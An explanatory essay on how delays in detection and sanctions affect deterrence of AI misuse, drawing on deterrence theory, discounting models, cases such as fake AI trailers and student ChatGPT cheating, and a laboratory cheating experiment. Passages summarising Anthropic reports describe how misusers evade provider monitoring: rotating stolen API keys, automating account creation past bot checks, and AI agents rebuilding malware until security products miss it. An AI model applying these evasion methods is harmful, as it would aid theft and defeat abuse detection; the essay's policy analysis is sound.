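# Delayed detection and the deterrence of AI misuse

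## When the reward comes before the punishment

Deterrence means preventing offences by threatening punishment. The idea comes from criminal law, but universities, online platforms and AI companies also rely on it when they forbid certain uses of AI and penalise violators. AI misuse here means using an AI system in a way that breaks the law or one of these institutions' rules, such as submitting a chatbot's essay as one's own or having a model carry out a data theft.

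Much of this misuse brings its reward quickly, while the penalty comes only after somebody notices, investigates and decides. The *payoff cycle* is the time from the act until the misuser secures the reward, and the *enforcement lag* is the time from the act until the misuser feels the first consequence.

### The two clocks in practice

Screen Culture and KH Studio were YouTube channels, based in India and Georgia, that used AI to make fake trailers for unreleased films. A trailer starts collecting views and advertising money as soon as it is online. The channels faced their first consequence in March 2025, when YouTube cut off their ad revenue within days of an investigation by the trade publication Deadline, as TechSpot reported. By then they had about 1.4 million and 685,000 subscribers, according to 9to5Google.

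YouTube let two channels that posted fake AI movie trailers earn money again after they made corrections, but they then went back to breaking its rules on spam and misleading metadata, a company spokesperson said in TheWrap's *YouTube Terminates 2 Channels Over Fake AI Movie Trailers*. YouTube shut both down in December 2025, after well over a billion views. TechSpot noted in a follow-up that one reason nobody had acted sooner was that several film studios had asked YouTube for the trailers' ad revenue instead of filing copyright complaints.

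At Brown University the economist Roberto Serrano let students take a difficult midterm at home in spring 2026. Austin (2026), in *Scores Fell 50% When College Professor Made Students Take In-Person Final*, recounts what followed. The class sat the exam on 5 March and averaged 96 out of 100, where earlier classes had averaged between 65 and 80. Forty students had full marks. Serrano's team ran the questions through ChatGPT, got similar answers, and Serrano then told the class by email that the midterm would count only if the final, now in person, came out roughly the same. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine missed the final. The rest averaged 48. (Honest students also do worse without unlimited time at home, so the gap does not measure how many cheated.)

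The midterm scores had looked like a reward students already had, but the email made them provisional again before they could determine anyone's course grade. Serrano publicly criticised the university's own response as weak, according to Fox News' *Ivy League professor rips university for lackluster response* (2026).

Data thieves get their reward much sooner. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money for not leaking it. In one breach of a software company, the intruders went from first access to bulk theft in hours. They also stole an API key, a credential that lets software use the model at the key owner's expense, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Anthropic banned the accounts it had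 traced to the group, but a ban does not recover stolen files or stop the extortion that follows, which brings its own reward only when a victim pays.

In principle, each kind of misuse has a *break-even lag*, the enforcement lag below which it is no longer worthwhile. This might be weeks for a channel that earns a little every day, but it is hours at most for a theft that takes an afternoon and is punished only by the loss of an account.

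### Certainty, severity and celerity

The vocabulary for such comparisons goes back to two eighteenth-century reformers, Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham. *Certainty* is the probability that the authorities catch and sanction an offender. *Severity* is how harsh the sanction is for the offender. *Celerity* is how quickly the sanction follows the offence, so a long enforcement lag means low celerity. Offenders act on the *perceived risk*, their own estimate of the chance of getting caught, which can be far from the true chance. Certainty usually gets the most weight of the three, for example in NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the research arm of the US Justice Department.

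Beccaria's *Of Crimes and Punishments* gives two reasons for punishing quickly. The first is that prompt punishment is more just, because it spares the accused the torment of uncertainty. Modern writers would speak of the *resolution of uncertainty*, the moment an offender learns whether they were caught, which can come well before the sanction. The second reason is psychological. The shorter the interval, the more firmly people associate the crime with its punishment, until thinking of the gain also brings the penalty to mind. After a long delay, onlookers see the punishment as a frightening spectacle and no longer connect it with the crime.

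In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham argues that the profit of an offence is usually more certain and more immediate than the punishment, so the punishment must be larger to outweigh it. One of his rules increases the punishment to make up for its uncertainty, and another increases it to make up for its delay. Under a further rule, the punishment of habitual offenders must also outweigh the profit of their undetected offences. Bentham had counterfeiters in mind, but an operator of a hundred fraudulent accounts fits the description well. His point about immediacy is related to the modern concept of *present bias*, the habit of giving extra weight to what happens now over anything that happens later.

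The two accounts differ when enforcement is slow. In Bentham's, a heavier penalty can make up for a slower one. Beccaria's leaves less room for that, because a heavier penalty doesn't restore the faded connection between the crime and its punishment. Beccaria thought punishment needs only to exceed the good expected from the crime, and that anything beyond that is tyranny. He counted the loss of the expected gain as part of the punishment. Taking back the reward therefore matters a great deal for grades, which can be revoked, and very little for stolen files, which can be copied and kept.

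Punishment can also reduce offending without relying on fear. In *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, Nagin separates three effects. *General deterrence* is the effect of a threatened sanction on people who have not received it. *Specific deterrence* is the effect of a sanction on the later behaviour of the person who received it. *Incapacitation* is a fall in offending that happens because the offender is shut out, whether or not they are deterred. YouTube's first suspension of the trailer channels was an attempt at specific deterrence, and it failed once the money came back. The termination incapacitated the channels, whatever their owners now think of the rules. It may also have scared other makers of fake trailers, which would be general deterrence.

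### The parts of the lag

An enforcement lag is made up of shorter delays. The Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2026), a German administrative court, dated each of them in a dispute over a university exam. The case involved a phone, not AI, but an AI case would go through the same procedure.

| Part of the lag | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Act to detection | The examiner found a switched-on phone on a student during the exam, 8 April 2024 | Same day |
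| Detection to decision | The examination board confirmed an attempt to cheat, 8 May 2024 | 30 days |
| Decision to notice | The examination office notified the student, 29 May 2024 | 21 days |
| Notice to sanction | The notice itself recorded the fail; the student's challenges ended in defeat in court on 10 March 2026 | None on paper, 21 months with the challenges |

The student knew during those first seven weeks that they were under suspicion, because the examiner had taken the phone away on the spot and the office had asked for an explanation by email on 26 April. By the time the court ruled, the student was studying the same subject in Leipzig.

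Detection takes longer with AI-written text because there is no glowing phone for a teacher to notice. In a school case recorded by Justiz Hamburg (2025), a pupil handed in a reading log on 12 May 2025. The English teacher suspected that ChatGPT had helped, largely because the pupil wrote a class test about the same book eleven days later in much weaker English.

Most remedies shorten only one part of the delay. Software that flags suspicious prompts as they arrive makes detection faster. More caseworkers, or clearer rules on what counts as proof, speed up the decision. Automatic messages shorten the wait for notice, and automatic suspension removes the wait between notice and sanction. A detector that works in a second barely shortens the total delay if its flags then wait a month for review.

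Cases also drop out at each stage before punishment. Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as the product of conditional probabilities, one for each stage. Suppose a platform detects 40 per cent of violations, decides against the offender in half of those cases, and imposes the sanction in half of the remainder. Certainty is then 10 per cent. Speeding up a stage can raise that figure if the platform reaches offenders before they disappear, or lower it if hasty decisions are overturned on appeal.

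Some delay is deliberate, as in a *ban wave*, where a platform holds back many bans and issues them together some time after detection. An institution can also lengthen the payoff cycle without changing the enforcement lag. A *payout hold*, for example, delays payment and cancels it if a violation comes to light in the meantime. Delaying rewards also makes honest people wait. In 2026, Mexico's national university, UNAM, annulled about 3,000 of some 150,000 online entrance exams on suspicion of cheating, with AI or with leaked questions, and suspended enrolment while it investigated. Applicants under no suspicion did not know whether they could start the semester, according to CNN's *A top Mexican university used AI to prevent exam cheating* (2026).

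### What different misusers stand to lose

The same sanction, after the same delay, can cost one person a degree and another a few minutes of signing up again.

A student has one name and one academic record, so a university can still punish misuse that it discovers late. Hochschule Stralsund (2026), a German university, warns that unauthorised use of generative AI can lead to a fail and, in serious cases, exclusion from further exams. In February 2026, a court in Kassel upheld the exclusion of two students from retakes over AI use, according to OECD's *German Court Upholds Student Exclusion for Unauthorized AI Use in Exams* (2026). A Dubai court left in place a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis, as Ali reported in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme*. The institution can also take back the reward. Drexel University's *Withdrawal of Degree*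 policy allows the university to revoke a degree if it discovers that the work behind it was false. A late sanction can still hurt a student badly, perhaps more than an early one, because the student has more years of study to lose.

A creator with an audience risks losing that audience. The money already earned is usually safe, but the subscribers do not transfer to a new channel. TheWrap found that after the termination, a dormant sister channel, Screen Culture Plus, was still up with a little over 28,000 subscribers, about a fiftieth of what the main channel had.

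For a fraudster with disposable accounts, what matters is the *replacement cost*, the amount a banned user must spend to get back in with a new account. One financially motivated group in the Anthropic report had automated account creation. Bots signed up on exchanges and marketplaces from disguised connections, paid services solved the tests meant to stop bots, and the group stored the verified accounts for later. For such a group, a ban is a running expense. Cancelling a stolen API key is hardly even an expense for the thief, who moves on to another key, and it disrupts the customer who owns the cancelled one.

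State-backed groups want information, and a sponsor presumably shields their members from prosecution. A ban delays them and deprives them of tools. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Publicity may not discourage imitators either. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) exposed a Chinese state-sponsored operation that the company had detected that September. By 2026 Anthropic was finding criminals and lone activists who worked the same way.

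These categories describe what someone has at stake, and one person can fall under several. Anthropic identified two operators in another espionage campaign as undergraduates at a Chinese university, one of whom was interviewing for jobs. Being publicly named might matter a good deal to that student, even if a ban from Claude would do little to hinder the campaign.

### Why a fall in violations may not be deterrence

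When a platform speeds up its enforcement, violations can drop even if offenders become no more cautious. Suppose a scammer posts one fraudulent advertisement a day and loses the account after 20 days. If the platform starts banning accounts after two days, the number of advertisements per account falls by 90 per cent, from 20 to 2, though the scammer is just as willing to offend. If a new account takes a day to set up, the scammer still posts 14 advertisements in three weeks, compared with 20 before. The true fall is 30 per cent, and it comes entirely from incapacitation (the scammer cannot post while setting up a new account) rather than deterrence. Criminologists have made the same mistake, and Nagin faults the studies of imprisonment from the 1960s and 1970s for mixing the two effects.

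Offenders may also have moved elsewhere. When the ShinyHunters affiliates obtained a victim's API keys, they switched their own attack work to those keys, so violations on their original accounts would have fallen. Others move to a rival service, or to a model they can run on their own machines, where no provider monitors their use.

Violations may also continue while fewer of them are detected. A lone activist in Anthropic's report rotated stolen keys so that the traffic blended in with that of their rightful owners. If detection drops from half of all violations to a quarter, the recorded number halves even when the actual number stays the same. In a milder example, the trailer channels sometimes added labels such as "fan trailer" or "parody", according to heise online's *YouTube bans two popular channels over AI-generated fake trailers*. It is hard to tell from outside whether such labels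 were meant to follow the rules or to hide a violation.

A count of violations is not enough to tell these apart. General deterrence should appear among people who knew about the faster enforcement but were never subject to it. Random checks, done with the same care before and after the change, can find some of the violations that routine detection misses, and tracking people across accounts finds some of those who moved. Specific deterrence can be measured only once offenders are free to offend again. For example, if the trailer channels' violations had been counted only between their corrections and their return to the revenue programme, enforcement would have seemed to work.

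## What theory predicts about delayed punishment

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that people commit crimes when the benefits to them exceed the costs, as with most other things people do. Entorf (2012), in *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence*, gives a small example. A parking space costs 3 euros, the fine for not paying is 20 euros, and wardens catch one non-payer in ten. The expected fine is then 2 euros, so a driver who neither likes nor fears risk won't bother with the meter. In general, an offence pays if

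gain > probability of the sanction × size of the sanction.

Critics dispute how many offenders reason like this. Entorf summarises a meta-analysis of 700 studies in which speeding, tax evasion, serious theft and fraud were among the offences that best fitted the deterrence hypothesis. Manslaughter and drug dealing hardly fitted it. Exam cheating and online scams look more like the first group.

Becker's condition does not account for when the sanction arrives. If an offence gains the offender 100 and carries a sanction of 500 with a probability of 0.3, the expected sanction is 150. This exceeds the gain whether the sanction arrives tomorrow or in five years.

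### Adding the delay

Economists account for delay with a *discount factor*, the weight a person gives to something one period away compared with the same thing now. Someone with a daily discount factor of 0.999 treats a loss of 1,000 tomorrow like a loss of 999 today, and the weight shrinks in the same proportion with each further day. The expected sanction of 150 counts as about 146 after 30 days and about 104 after a year. The offence becomes worthwhile only when the enforcement lag exceeds about 405 days. If misusers think this way, shortening a university's misconduct procedure from 60 days to 30 raises the discounted expected sanction from about 141 to 146, a change few students would notice.

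The figure of 0.999 is close to an estimate for real offenders. *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence* (Mastrobuoni and Rivers, 2016) studies a collective pardon that released more than 20,000 Italian prisoners in 2006. Anyone who reoffended and was convicted would serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one. Among people with the same original sentence, the remainder depended only on when they had entered prison, so otherwise similar people faced different amounts of extra prison time. Reoffending over the next 17 months fell as the remainder grew, but each added year reduced it by less, because people who discount the future care little about the last years of a long sentence. The paper uses this pattern to estimate an average discount factor of 0.74 a year, or about 0.9992 a day.

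The estimated discount factor varied widely around the average, from 0.66 for immigrants and 0.70 for drug offenders to 0.99 for the better educated. At 0.66, a sanction of 150 that comes a year late counts as 99, so the gain from the offence in the example slightly exceeds it.

Discounting also limits Bentham's remedy of making a slow punishment heavier. The remedy works for fines. With a daily discount factor of 0.999, a fine of about 720 a year from now deters as well as 500 today. But offenders serve prison terms and suspensions over time, and a heavier sentence adds time only at the end. At the Italian average, doubling a five-year sentence makes it only 22 per cent worse for the offender, and doubling a ten-year sentence makes it 5 per cent worse. Similarly, a permanent ban from a service is less than 30 per cent worse than a five-year ban. Raising the probability of punishment avoids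 this problem because it makes offenders more likely to serve the early years too.

Discounting may help to explain why certainty seems to deter more than severity. Entorf cites a review of 20 studies in which a 10 per cent rise in the probability of punishment typically went with 7 per cent less crime, compared with 4 per cent less for an equal rise in severity. Those studies compared places at one point in time, so crime rates may also have influenced punishment. In standard models, this pattern would mean that criminals enjoy risk. *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences* offers discounting as an explanation that does not require this assumption.

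### Present bias

Economists model present bias as a single reduction in the weight people give to anything in the future, however near. With a weight of 0.6, any delay cuts the expected sanction in the example from 150 to 90, which makes the offence worthwhile to the offender. Further delay then weakens deterrence only slightly.

A third possibility is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which value falls quickly at first and more slowly later. The usual formula divides the amount by 1 + *kD*, where *D* is the delay and *k* sets the steepness. The table uses an illustrative *k* of 0.01 per day. The offender gains 100 from the offence, and so has a net gain wherever the discounted penalty is below 100.

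| Delay of the sanction | Ordinary discounting (0.999 a day) | Present bias alone (0.6) | Hyperbolic discounting (*k* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 1 day | 150 | 90 | 149 |
| 30 days | 146 | 90 | 115 |
| 1 year | 104 | 90 | 32 |

The value of faster enforcement depends heavily on how the misuser discounts future punishment. Cutting the lag from 30 days to one raises the expected sanction by 4 under ordinary discounting and by 34 under hyperbolic discounting, but does not change it under present bias.

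*Celerity of punishment and deterrence* (Friehe and Miceli, 2023) considers discounting and present bias together. *Inmate Assistance Programs* (Friehe and Mungan, 2024) isolates present bias by assuming no ordinary discounting, so the offenders in its model distinguish only between now and later.

Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, include both ordinary discounting and present bias in a model of speeding. Their driver expects a ticket either in the next period or in the one after. If a period lasts 30 days and the daily discount factor is 0.999, expecting the earlier ticket instead of the later one raises the driver's perceived cost of speeding by only 3 per cent. Strong present bias doesn't change that percentage, because it discounts both tickets equally.

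None of these models specifies how long the present lasts. For someone using an AI system, it might be the few minutes until they close the chat, or the whole evening. A refusal in the middle of a task surely falls within the present, but a ban two days later probably does not. If so, a platform could spend heavily on cutting the delay before a ban from 30 days to two and deter almost no one else.

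Present bias also leads some people to break rules they meant to keep. Suppose that a week before an essay is due, a student considers having a chatbot write it. The benefit and the possible punishment are both in the future, so the student discounts the benefit from 100 to 60 and the punishment to 90, and decides against it. On the last evening the benefit is immediate and counts as the full 100, while the punishment still counts as 90, so the student uses the chatbot. The law review article *Present Bias and Criminal Law* describes this reversal and proposes either bringing the costs of crime into the present or pushing the benefits into the future. If the student's benefit also came later, the comparison on the last evening would again be 60 against 90. A payout hold delays the benefit in this way when the benefit is money. The article also favours arrests soon after the offence, and describes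 making such arrests possible as an overlooked benefit of undercover operations.

The effect of delayed punishment depends heavily on whether people recognize their own present bias. Friehe and Mungan distinguish naive offenders, who expect to be free of the bias next time, from sophisticated ones, who know they will give in to it again. A sophisticated student might arrange to write the essay somewhere without internet access, while a naive one sees no need to and may keep believing each new resolution.

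### How impatient are offenders?

Impatient people seem to commit more crime. *Time Discounting and Criminal Behavior* (Akerlund, Golsteyn and colleagues) linked a survey of Swedish 13-year-olds to about 18 years of crime records and found more crime among those with short time horizons. *Value preference in forensic population* (Sebalo, Darashkevich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of people with convictions and found that impatience was linked to crime in general but only tenuously to violence. In a British study that followed 411 men, those who preferred a small sum now to twice as much in a year went on to get more convictions. But a Dutch study of 215 men on parole, all with substance use disorders, found no link between impatience and either property or violent crime.

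These studies measure impatience for rewards, but deterrence depends on how people discount punishments. Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, note that people consistently discount losses less than gains, and that some studies find people don't discount losses at all, or even do the reverse. *Sex Differences and Effects of Predictive Cues on Delayed Punishment Discounting*, a study of rats, found no relation between how an animal discounted punishment and how it discounted reward. If people are similar, a misuser's impatience for money would not help much in predicting how they regard a ban next month.

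Two surveys on drunk driving come closer to the question. *Hyperbolic Time Discounting, Offender Time Preferences and Deterrence* (Loughran, Paternoster and Weiss, 2012) gave 478 students a scenario in which the benefits and costs of driving drunk came at various times, from that night to ten years later. Hyperbolic discounting fitted their answers better than discounting at a steady rate. Delaying the benefit by a week changed the students' stated intentions by nearly 10 per cent, and delaying it by a month changed them by 4 per cent. The abstract describes both changes as increases, which is odd because a later benefit should be less tempting. Delaying the costs had a smaller effect. *The Optimal Deterrence of Crime* (2019) surveyed 207 people and found a cluster who did not discount at all, with the rest spread over a long tail of higher rates. In a population like that, a faster sanction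 would have a large effect on a few people but none on many others.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to AI misuse. The Italian estimate comes from people with prison records and concerns delays of years. Students who paste an essay question into a chatbot are presumably more patient on average than people with prison records, though they may be less patient just before a deadline. Organised fraudsters run their operations as businesses, so impatience may matter less to them than running costs.

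### When a ban is a business expense

If a misuser's account earns 20 a day until the platform bans it, and a replacement costs 60, each account has to last three days to pay for itself. This break-even lag is the replacement cost divided by the daily earnings.

| Average lag before the ban | Earnings per account | Left after buying the account | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 600 | 540 | 18 |
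| 10 days | 200 | 140 | 14 |
| 5 days | 100 | 40 | 8 |
| 3 days | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 days | 40 | −20 | −10 |

Cutting the detection lag from 30 days to 10 reduces what each account earns from 600 to 200. Misuse is still profitable, and because the misuser opens a new account straight away, the daily profit drops only from 18 to 14. Cutting the lag by another seven days removes the remaining 14. A platform halfway through such a programme might wrongly conclude that faster detection does not deter misuse, because it has not yet reached the break-even lag.

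Certainty and speed are hard to tell apart when detecting misuse. If a platform has a one-in-ten chance of catching an account on any given day, the account lasts ten days on average. Doubling that chance cuts the average to five days, which could be described as an improvement in either certainty or speed.

The example assumes that the platform eventually bans every account, and that the misuser has steady earnings, keeps them, can immediately replace an account at a constant price, and has nothing else to lose. It also leaves out the value of the misuser's time. Real cases depart from these assumptions in ways that can make misuse more or less worthwhile than in the example.

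If a new account earns nothing for its first five days, perhaps because it has no followers yet, the break-even lag rises to 8 days. It shrinks to hours if the reward is a database that the misuser can copy in an afternoon.

A penalty beyond the ban can deter misuse more than faster detection does. Suppose that three bans in ten lead to a further penalty of 500, such as a lawsuit or a frozen bank account. This adds 150 to the expected cost of each ban and raises the break-even lag from 3 days to 10.5. The platform that cut its lag to 10 days, with little benefit, now makes misuse unprofitable without any faster detection. But the penalty has to reach the person behind the account, which is difficult when that person is anonymous or lives in another jurisdiction.

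The prospect of losing a valuable account has a similar effect. Suppose a video channel is worth 600 to its owner in future honest income, and breaking the rules would bring in an extra 8 a day. The owner would need 75 days of undetected misuse to make up for losing the channel, so the threat of losing it deters misuse even if detection takes two months. The same delay would make misuse worthwhile for someone with an account worth 60 and no plans for it.

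Platforms can also raise the replacement cost directly, for example by requiring a phone number or a deposit. Doubling the cost from 60 to 120 doubles the break-even lag to 6 days. Present bias helps the platform here, because the misuser pays for the account now and earns the money later. With a weight of 0.6 on future income, 20 a day feels like 12, so even an account that costs 60 has to last 5 days to seem worth buying. *Present Bias and Criminal Law* similarly argues that private crime prevention works better on present-biased offenders if it burdens them at the moment of the crime. But honest newcomers also have to pay, and they may be present-biased too.

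### Dread of the pending sanction

So far delay has either weakened deterrence or left it unchanged. Some economists and criminologists think delay can strengthen deterrence, because waiting for something bad is unpleasant in itself.

George Loewenstein argued in 1987 that a person who expects a painful event suffers in advance and may prefer to get it over with. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy extended the idea in 2001 to uncertain outcomes, where the suffering is anxiety. Buckenmaier and colleagues derive two predictions from this work, which they went on to test in the laboratory. Delaying the punishment but not the verdict increases deterrence if dread outweighs discounting. Delaying the verdict but not the punishment also increases deterrence if the anxiety beforehand is strong enough.

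Suppose that offenders lose 2 a day from worry while they wait to learn whether they have been caught. A 30-day wait adds 60, which raises the total expected loss in the original example from 146 to 206. If offenders learned the verdict at once and waited 30 days for the punishment, only the three in ten who were caught would dread it, and the average loss from worry would be 18. Uncertainty deters more than dread of a known punishment because it also worries offenders who get away with it. It also worries innocent people who fear a false accusation, which is close to Beccaria's objection to it.

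The worry cannot continue at that rate for ever. At 2 a day, a year of waiting would be worse than the sanction of 500, and few people are likely to worry that steadily about a possible letter from an examination board. Dread also requires people to know that they did something wrong and to believe that somebody may find out. Dušek and Traxler doubt that it applies to their speeding drivers, some of whom may not realise that they have committed an offence until the ticket arrives. In Caplin and Leahy's account, anxiety depends on both the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment, so a fraudster with a disposable account should feel little of it. Dread is more plausible for a student with a degree at stake. Even then, it can prevent a first offence only if the student foresees it, and a present-biased student will discount next week's anxiety as well as next month's punishment.

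Criminologists have begun to take seriously the idea that delay can make a punishment worse. Jaynes and Wilson (2022), in *Dreading delayed punishment*, argue against the traditional assumption that people prefer to be punished later. They suggest that people prefer to be punished immediately, which would make waiting an extra penalty. Nagin thinks the effect of delay depends on the type of punishment. Paying a fine later is always an advantage, but it can be rational to want to get other punishments over with. By that reasoning, delay would weaken the deterrent effect of losing advertising revenue but might strengthen that of a disciplinary hearing.

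### Learning by association

Beccaria's argument that people stop connecting a crime with a late punishment is a theory of learning, and it has some support from animal research. *Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex and Basolateral Amygdala Regulate Sensitivity to Delayed Punishment* (Liley, Gabriel and Simon, 2022) reports an experiment in which rats chose between one food pellet and three pellets that came with a mild electric shock. The rats avoided the larger reward when the shock was immediate, and the paper describes how delay causes punishment to be underestimated.

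The delays in such experiments are short, and early psychologists who studied the punishment of children also measured delay in seconds. Dušek and Traxler note that other scholars have questioned whether those findings apply to law enforcement. A rat has to work out what the shock was for, whereas a speeding driver gets a ticket with the date, time and place of the offence. Adults can connect two events months apart if somebody tells them that one caused the other.

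Dušek and Traxler suggest a version of Beccaria's argument that fits adults better, based on *mental accounting*, the habit of keeping gains and losses in separate mental categories. A driver who gets a ticket soon after speeding counts it as a cost of that drive. If the ticket arrives three months later, it feels like an unrelated bill and doesn't change the driver's view of speeding.

If delayed punishment deters less because people don't connect it to the offense, there may be ways to fix that other than punishing faster. In the study of predictive cues, rats discounted a delayed punishment less when a cue signaled that it was coming. For a platform, the equivalent might be an immediate message that identifies the offending post and warns of a penalty, even if the penalty takes weeks. Many automated ban notices instead cite a general policy without identifying what the user did.

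### Delay as a signal

A slow response may also signal that the enforcer is inefficient. Dušek and Traxler apply this idea to the decision whether to pay a speeding fine on time. Drivers do not know how likely the authority is to pursue unpaid fines or how large the late fee is. A ticket that arrives within days suggests an efficient office that will follow up, while one that arrives after three months suggests a disorganized office. The model therefore predicts that drivers who receive late tickets are less likely to pay on time. Some may also refuse out of resentment or because they no longer remember the drive.

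The same delay need not affect speeding itself, because even a late ticket shows that the cameras work. In this account, a delay changes behaviour only where people learn something new from it about their chances of being punished.

Before the first sanction, misusers can judge the risk only from the lack of a reaction. A new user might think it equally likely that a platform catches 30 per cent of violations within a day or catches none. After five violations and no reaction, the user should put the odds at about six to one that the platform catches nothing, and the perceived risk per violation falls from 15 per cent to about 4. If the platform in fact catches 30 per cent but takes a month to act, the delay leads the user to believe, wrongly, that it probably catches none. The eventual ban corrects the mistake for that user, but not for friends who heard during the month that the platform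 never checks, unless they hear about the ban as well.

### When enforcers fall behind

Long lags often come from overload, which also makes punishment less certain. The speed cameras that Dušek and Traxler studied in the Czech town of Říčany at first produced so many tickets that the office built up a massive backlog. Tickets went out up to three months late until the town hired more staff and changed its procedures. The authority had only a year from the offence to collect a fine, so the delay left less time to pursue drivers who did not pay.

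A review backlog can both delay sanctions and make them less likely. Suppose a platform receives 200 cases a day and its reviewers can decide only 100. The backlog grows by 100 cases a day, so after 30 days a new case waits 30 days. Suppose also that a case is no longer worth deciding after 30 days, because the platform has deleted the logs or the user has abandoned the account. From then on, half of all cases expire without a decision, which halves the chance of a sanction, and the average sanctioned offender waits a month.

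In the original example, the probability of punishment falls from 0.3 to 0.15. This cuts the expected sanction from 150 to 75, and the 30-day delay takes off about 2 more. The gain from the offence now exceeds the expected sanction, almost entirely because fewer offences are punished. Anyone who compared this platform with a faster one would find more misuse where enforcement is slower, and might wrongly attribute it to the delay itself.

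The order in which reviewers take cases also affects how soon offenders are punished. If reviewers take the oldest cases first, they punish half the offenders after 30 days, whereas if they take the newest first, they punish half on the same day. The chance of punishment is the same under both rules, so switching from one to the other would be a fair test of speed alone.

Overload can also sustain itself. Suppose reviewers can sanction 30 offenders a day. With 100 offences a day, the chance of a sanction is 0.3, and an offence worth 100 is not worthwhile. If a burst of misuse raises the number to 200, the chance drops to 0.15, and the same offence becomes worthwhile for people who had held back. Their offences lower the chance further, so misuse can stay high after the cause of the burst has gone. Automation makes such bursts easier to produce, since a script can open accounts faster than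 a company can hire reviewers. To get out of this state, the platform may need to increase review capacity temporarily or concentrate on one group of offenders until that group stops offending.

### Where the theories disagree

- Shortening the lag from a month to a few days. Ordinary discounting and present bias both predict almost no change. Hyperbolic discounting and signalling predict less misuse. For people with replaceable accounts, the effect is small until the lag nears the break-even point and large from there on.
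- Responding within seconds or minutes. Present bias and learning by association predict a large improvement over a response the next day, and ordinary discounting predicts none.
- Keeping offenders unsure whether anyone caught them. Dread predicts that this deters people with something to lose. Signalling predicts the opposite, because offenders take silence for safety. Under ordinary discounting, the moment of the verdict makes no difference.
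- Telling offenders at once and punishing them later. Learning by association and signalling predict that the early notice recovers most of what the delay loses. Discounting predicts no benefit from the notice, and dread predicts a loss if the anxiety of not knowing was doing the deterring.
- Making a late sanction heavier. Discounting predicts that a large enough fine compensates for delay, and learning by association predicts that it does not.
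- Delaying the reward by a few days without catching anyone new. Present bias predicts a marked fall in misuse, and ordinary discounting predicts hardly any.

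## Laboratory experiments on delayed sanctions

Laboratory experiments can change when a punishment arrives while holding its probability and size constant. This is hard to do elsewhere, because faster enforcement usually also changes how many offenders get caught. The most detailed experiment of this kind, a card game by Buckenmaier and colleagues, separates the wait for the verdict from the wait for the punishment, two delays that often occur together.

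### A card game with four chances to cheat

The 296 participants, some of them students, each played 28 rounds of a guessing game at a Harvard laboratory. In each round the computer drew one of 32 cards. A correct guess earned 10 units (worth $1) and a wrong guess earned 4, so an honest player would earn about 4.2 units a round on average.

In four of the rounds, the screen also offered an option to cheat. Anyone who chose it got the right card and the full 10 units. According to the instructions, which Buckenmaier and colleagues reproduce, an investigation would follow every act of cheating and detect one in four. A detected cheater paid a fine of 10 units and sat out a round, waiting 60 seconds and earning nothing. After the expected punishment, cheating still earned about 6.5 units on average. Honesty would have been more profitable only if the chance of detection had exceeded 41 per cent.

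To give the choice some moral weight, the experimenters set up a charity fund of 250 units for each participant and deducted 50 whenever that participant cheated. At the end of a session they picked one person at random and donated what was left in that person's fund to Doctors Without Borders. An average session had about nine people, so each act of cheating cost the charity an expected 5 units or so, more than twice what the cheater gained. (Participants could not have worked this out, because they did not know how many others were taking part.)

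Each opportunity to cheat was followed by five rounds without one, so every case was closed before the next opportunity. The four conditions differed only in timing. In the table, rounds are counted from the act of cheating, and "cheating" is the share of the four opportunities that participants took.

| Verdict | Punishment | Participants | Cheating | Repeat cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same round | 1 round later | 66 | 38.2% | 20.0% |
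| Same round | 3 rounds later | 85 | 53.2% | 25.2% |
| 2 rounds later | 3 rounds later | 69 | 50.4% | 22.2% |
| 2 rounds later | 5 rounds later | 76 | 37.5% | 15.2% |

When the punishment came three rounds after the act, making people wait for the verdict instead of telling them at once had no measurable effect on how often they cheated. The enforcement lag did seem to matter. People cheated least with the shortest and longest lags, and most with the lag in between.

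The evidence for this pattern is moderate. Cheating was lower with no delay (p = 0.03) and with both delays (p = 0.02) than with an immediate verdict and a late punishment. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if timing had no effect. Comparing the same two conditions with a late verdict and a prompt punishment gave p-values of 0.09 and 0.07. Four conditions allow six comparisons, and the simplest correction for that many would require a p-value below about 0.008, which none of these reaches. When Buckenmaier and colleagues analysed the sexes separately, the effects were significant only for women. The estimates for men were in the same direction but too imprecise to show whether men responded.

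Buckenmaier and colleagues conclude that punishment should come either quickly or late and after a period of uncertainty. They suspect that the delay in punishment, rather than the uncertainty, explains why people cheated so little when late punishment followed a period of uncertainty. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that people cheated most when punishment was late and there was no uncertainty.

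The delays were also very short. A whole session took about 45 minutes, so a lag of five rounds lasted only a few minutes. Because participants received all their earnings at the end, a late fine did not let anyone keep money for longer. In practice, the delay postponed only the missed round and its 60-second wait. Buckenmaier and colleagues call for studies in which the delay extends to the payout.

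### Cheating again after a punishment

Repeat cheating followed the same order as cheating overall. Buckenmaier and colleagues define the repeat-cheating rates as a share of the opportunities that remained after a person's first offence, but the numbers do not fit this definition. The 85 people with an immediate verdict and a late punishment cheated about 181 times. At most 85 of those were first offences, which leaves at least 96 repeats out of at most 255 later opportunities, or 38 per cent rather than the reported 25.2. The rates presumably measure something else, so it is safer to rely only on their order, which also appears in a separate regression on people who had already cheated.

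In that regression, the odds of cheating at the next opportunity were about 3.6 times as high for cheaters who had just been punished as for cheaters who had got away with it. Chance decided who got caught, so the two groups should have been alike beforehand. Buckenmaier and colleagues think the punished cheaters were trying to win back what they had lost. They found no sign that the effect depended on how quickly the punishment came, but each condition had so few punished cheaters that the experiment could have missed a large difference.

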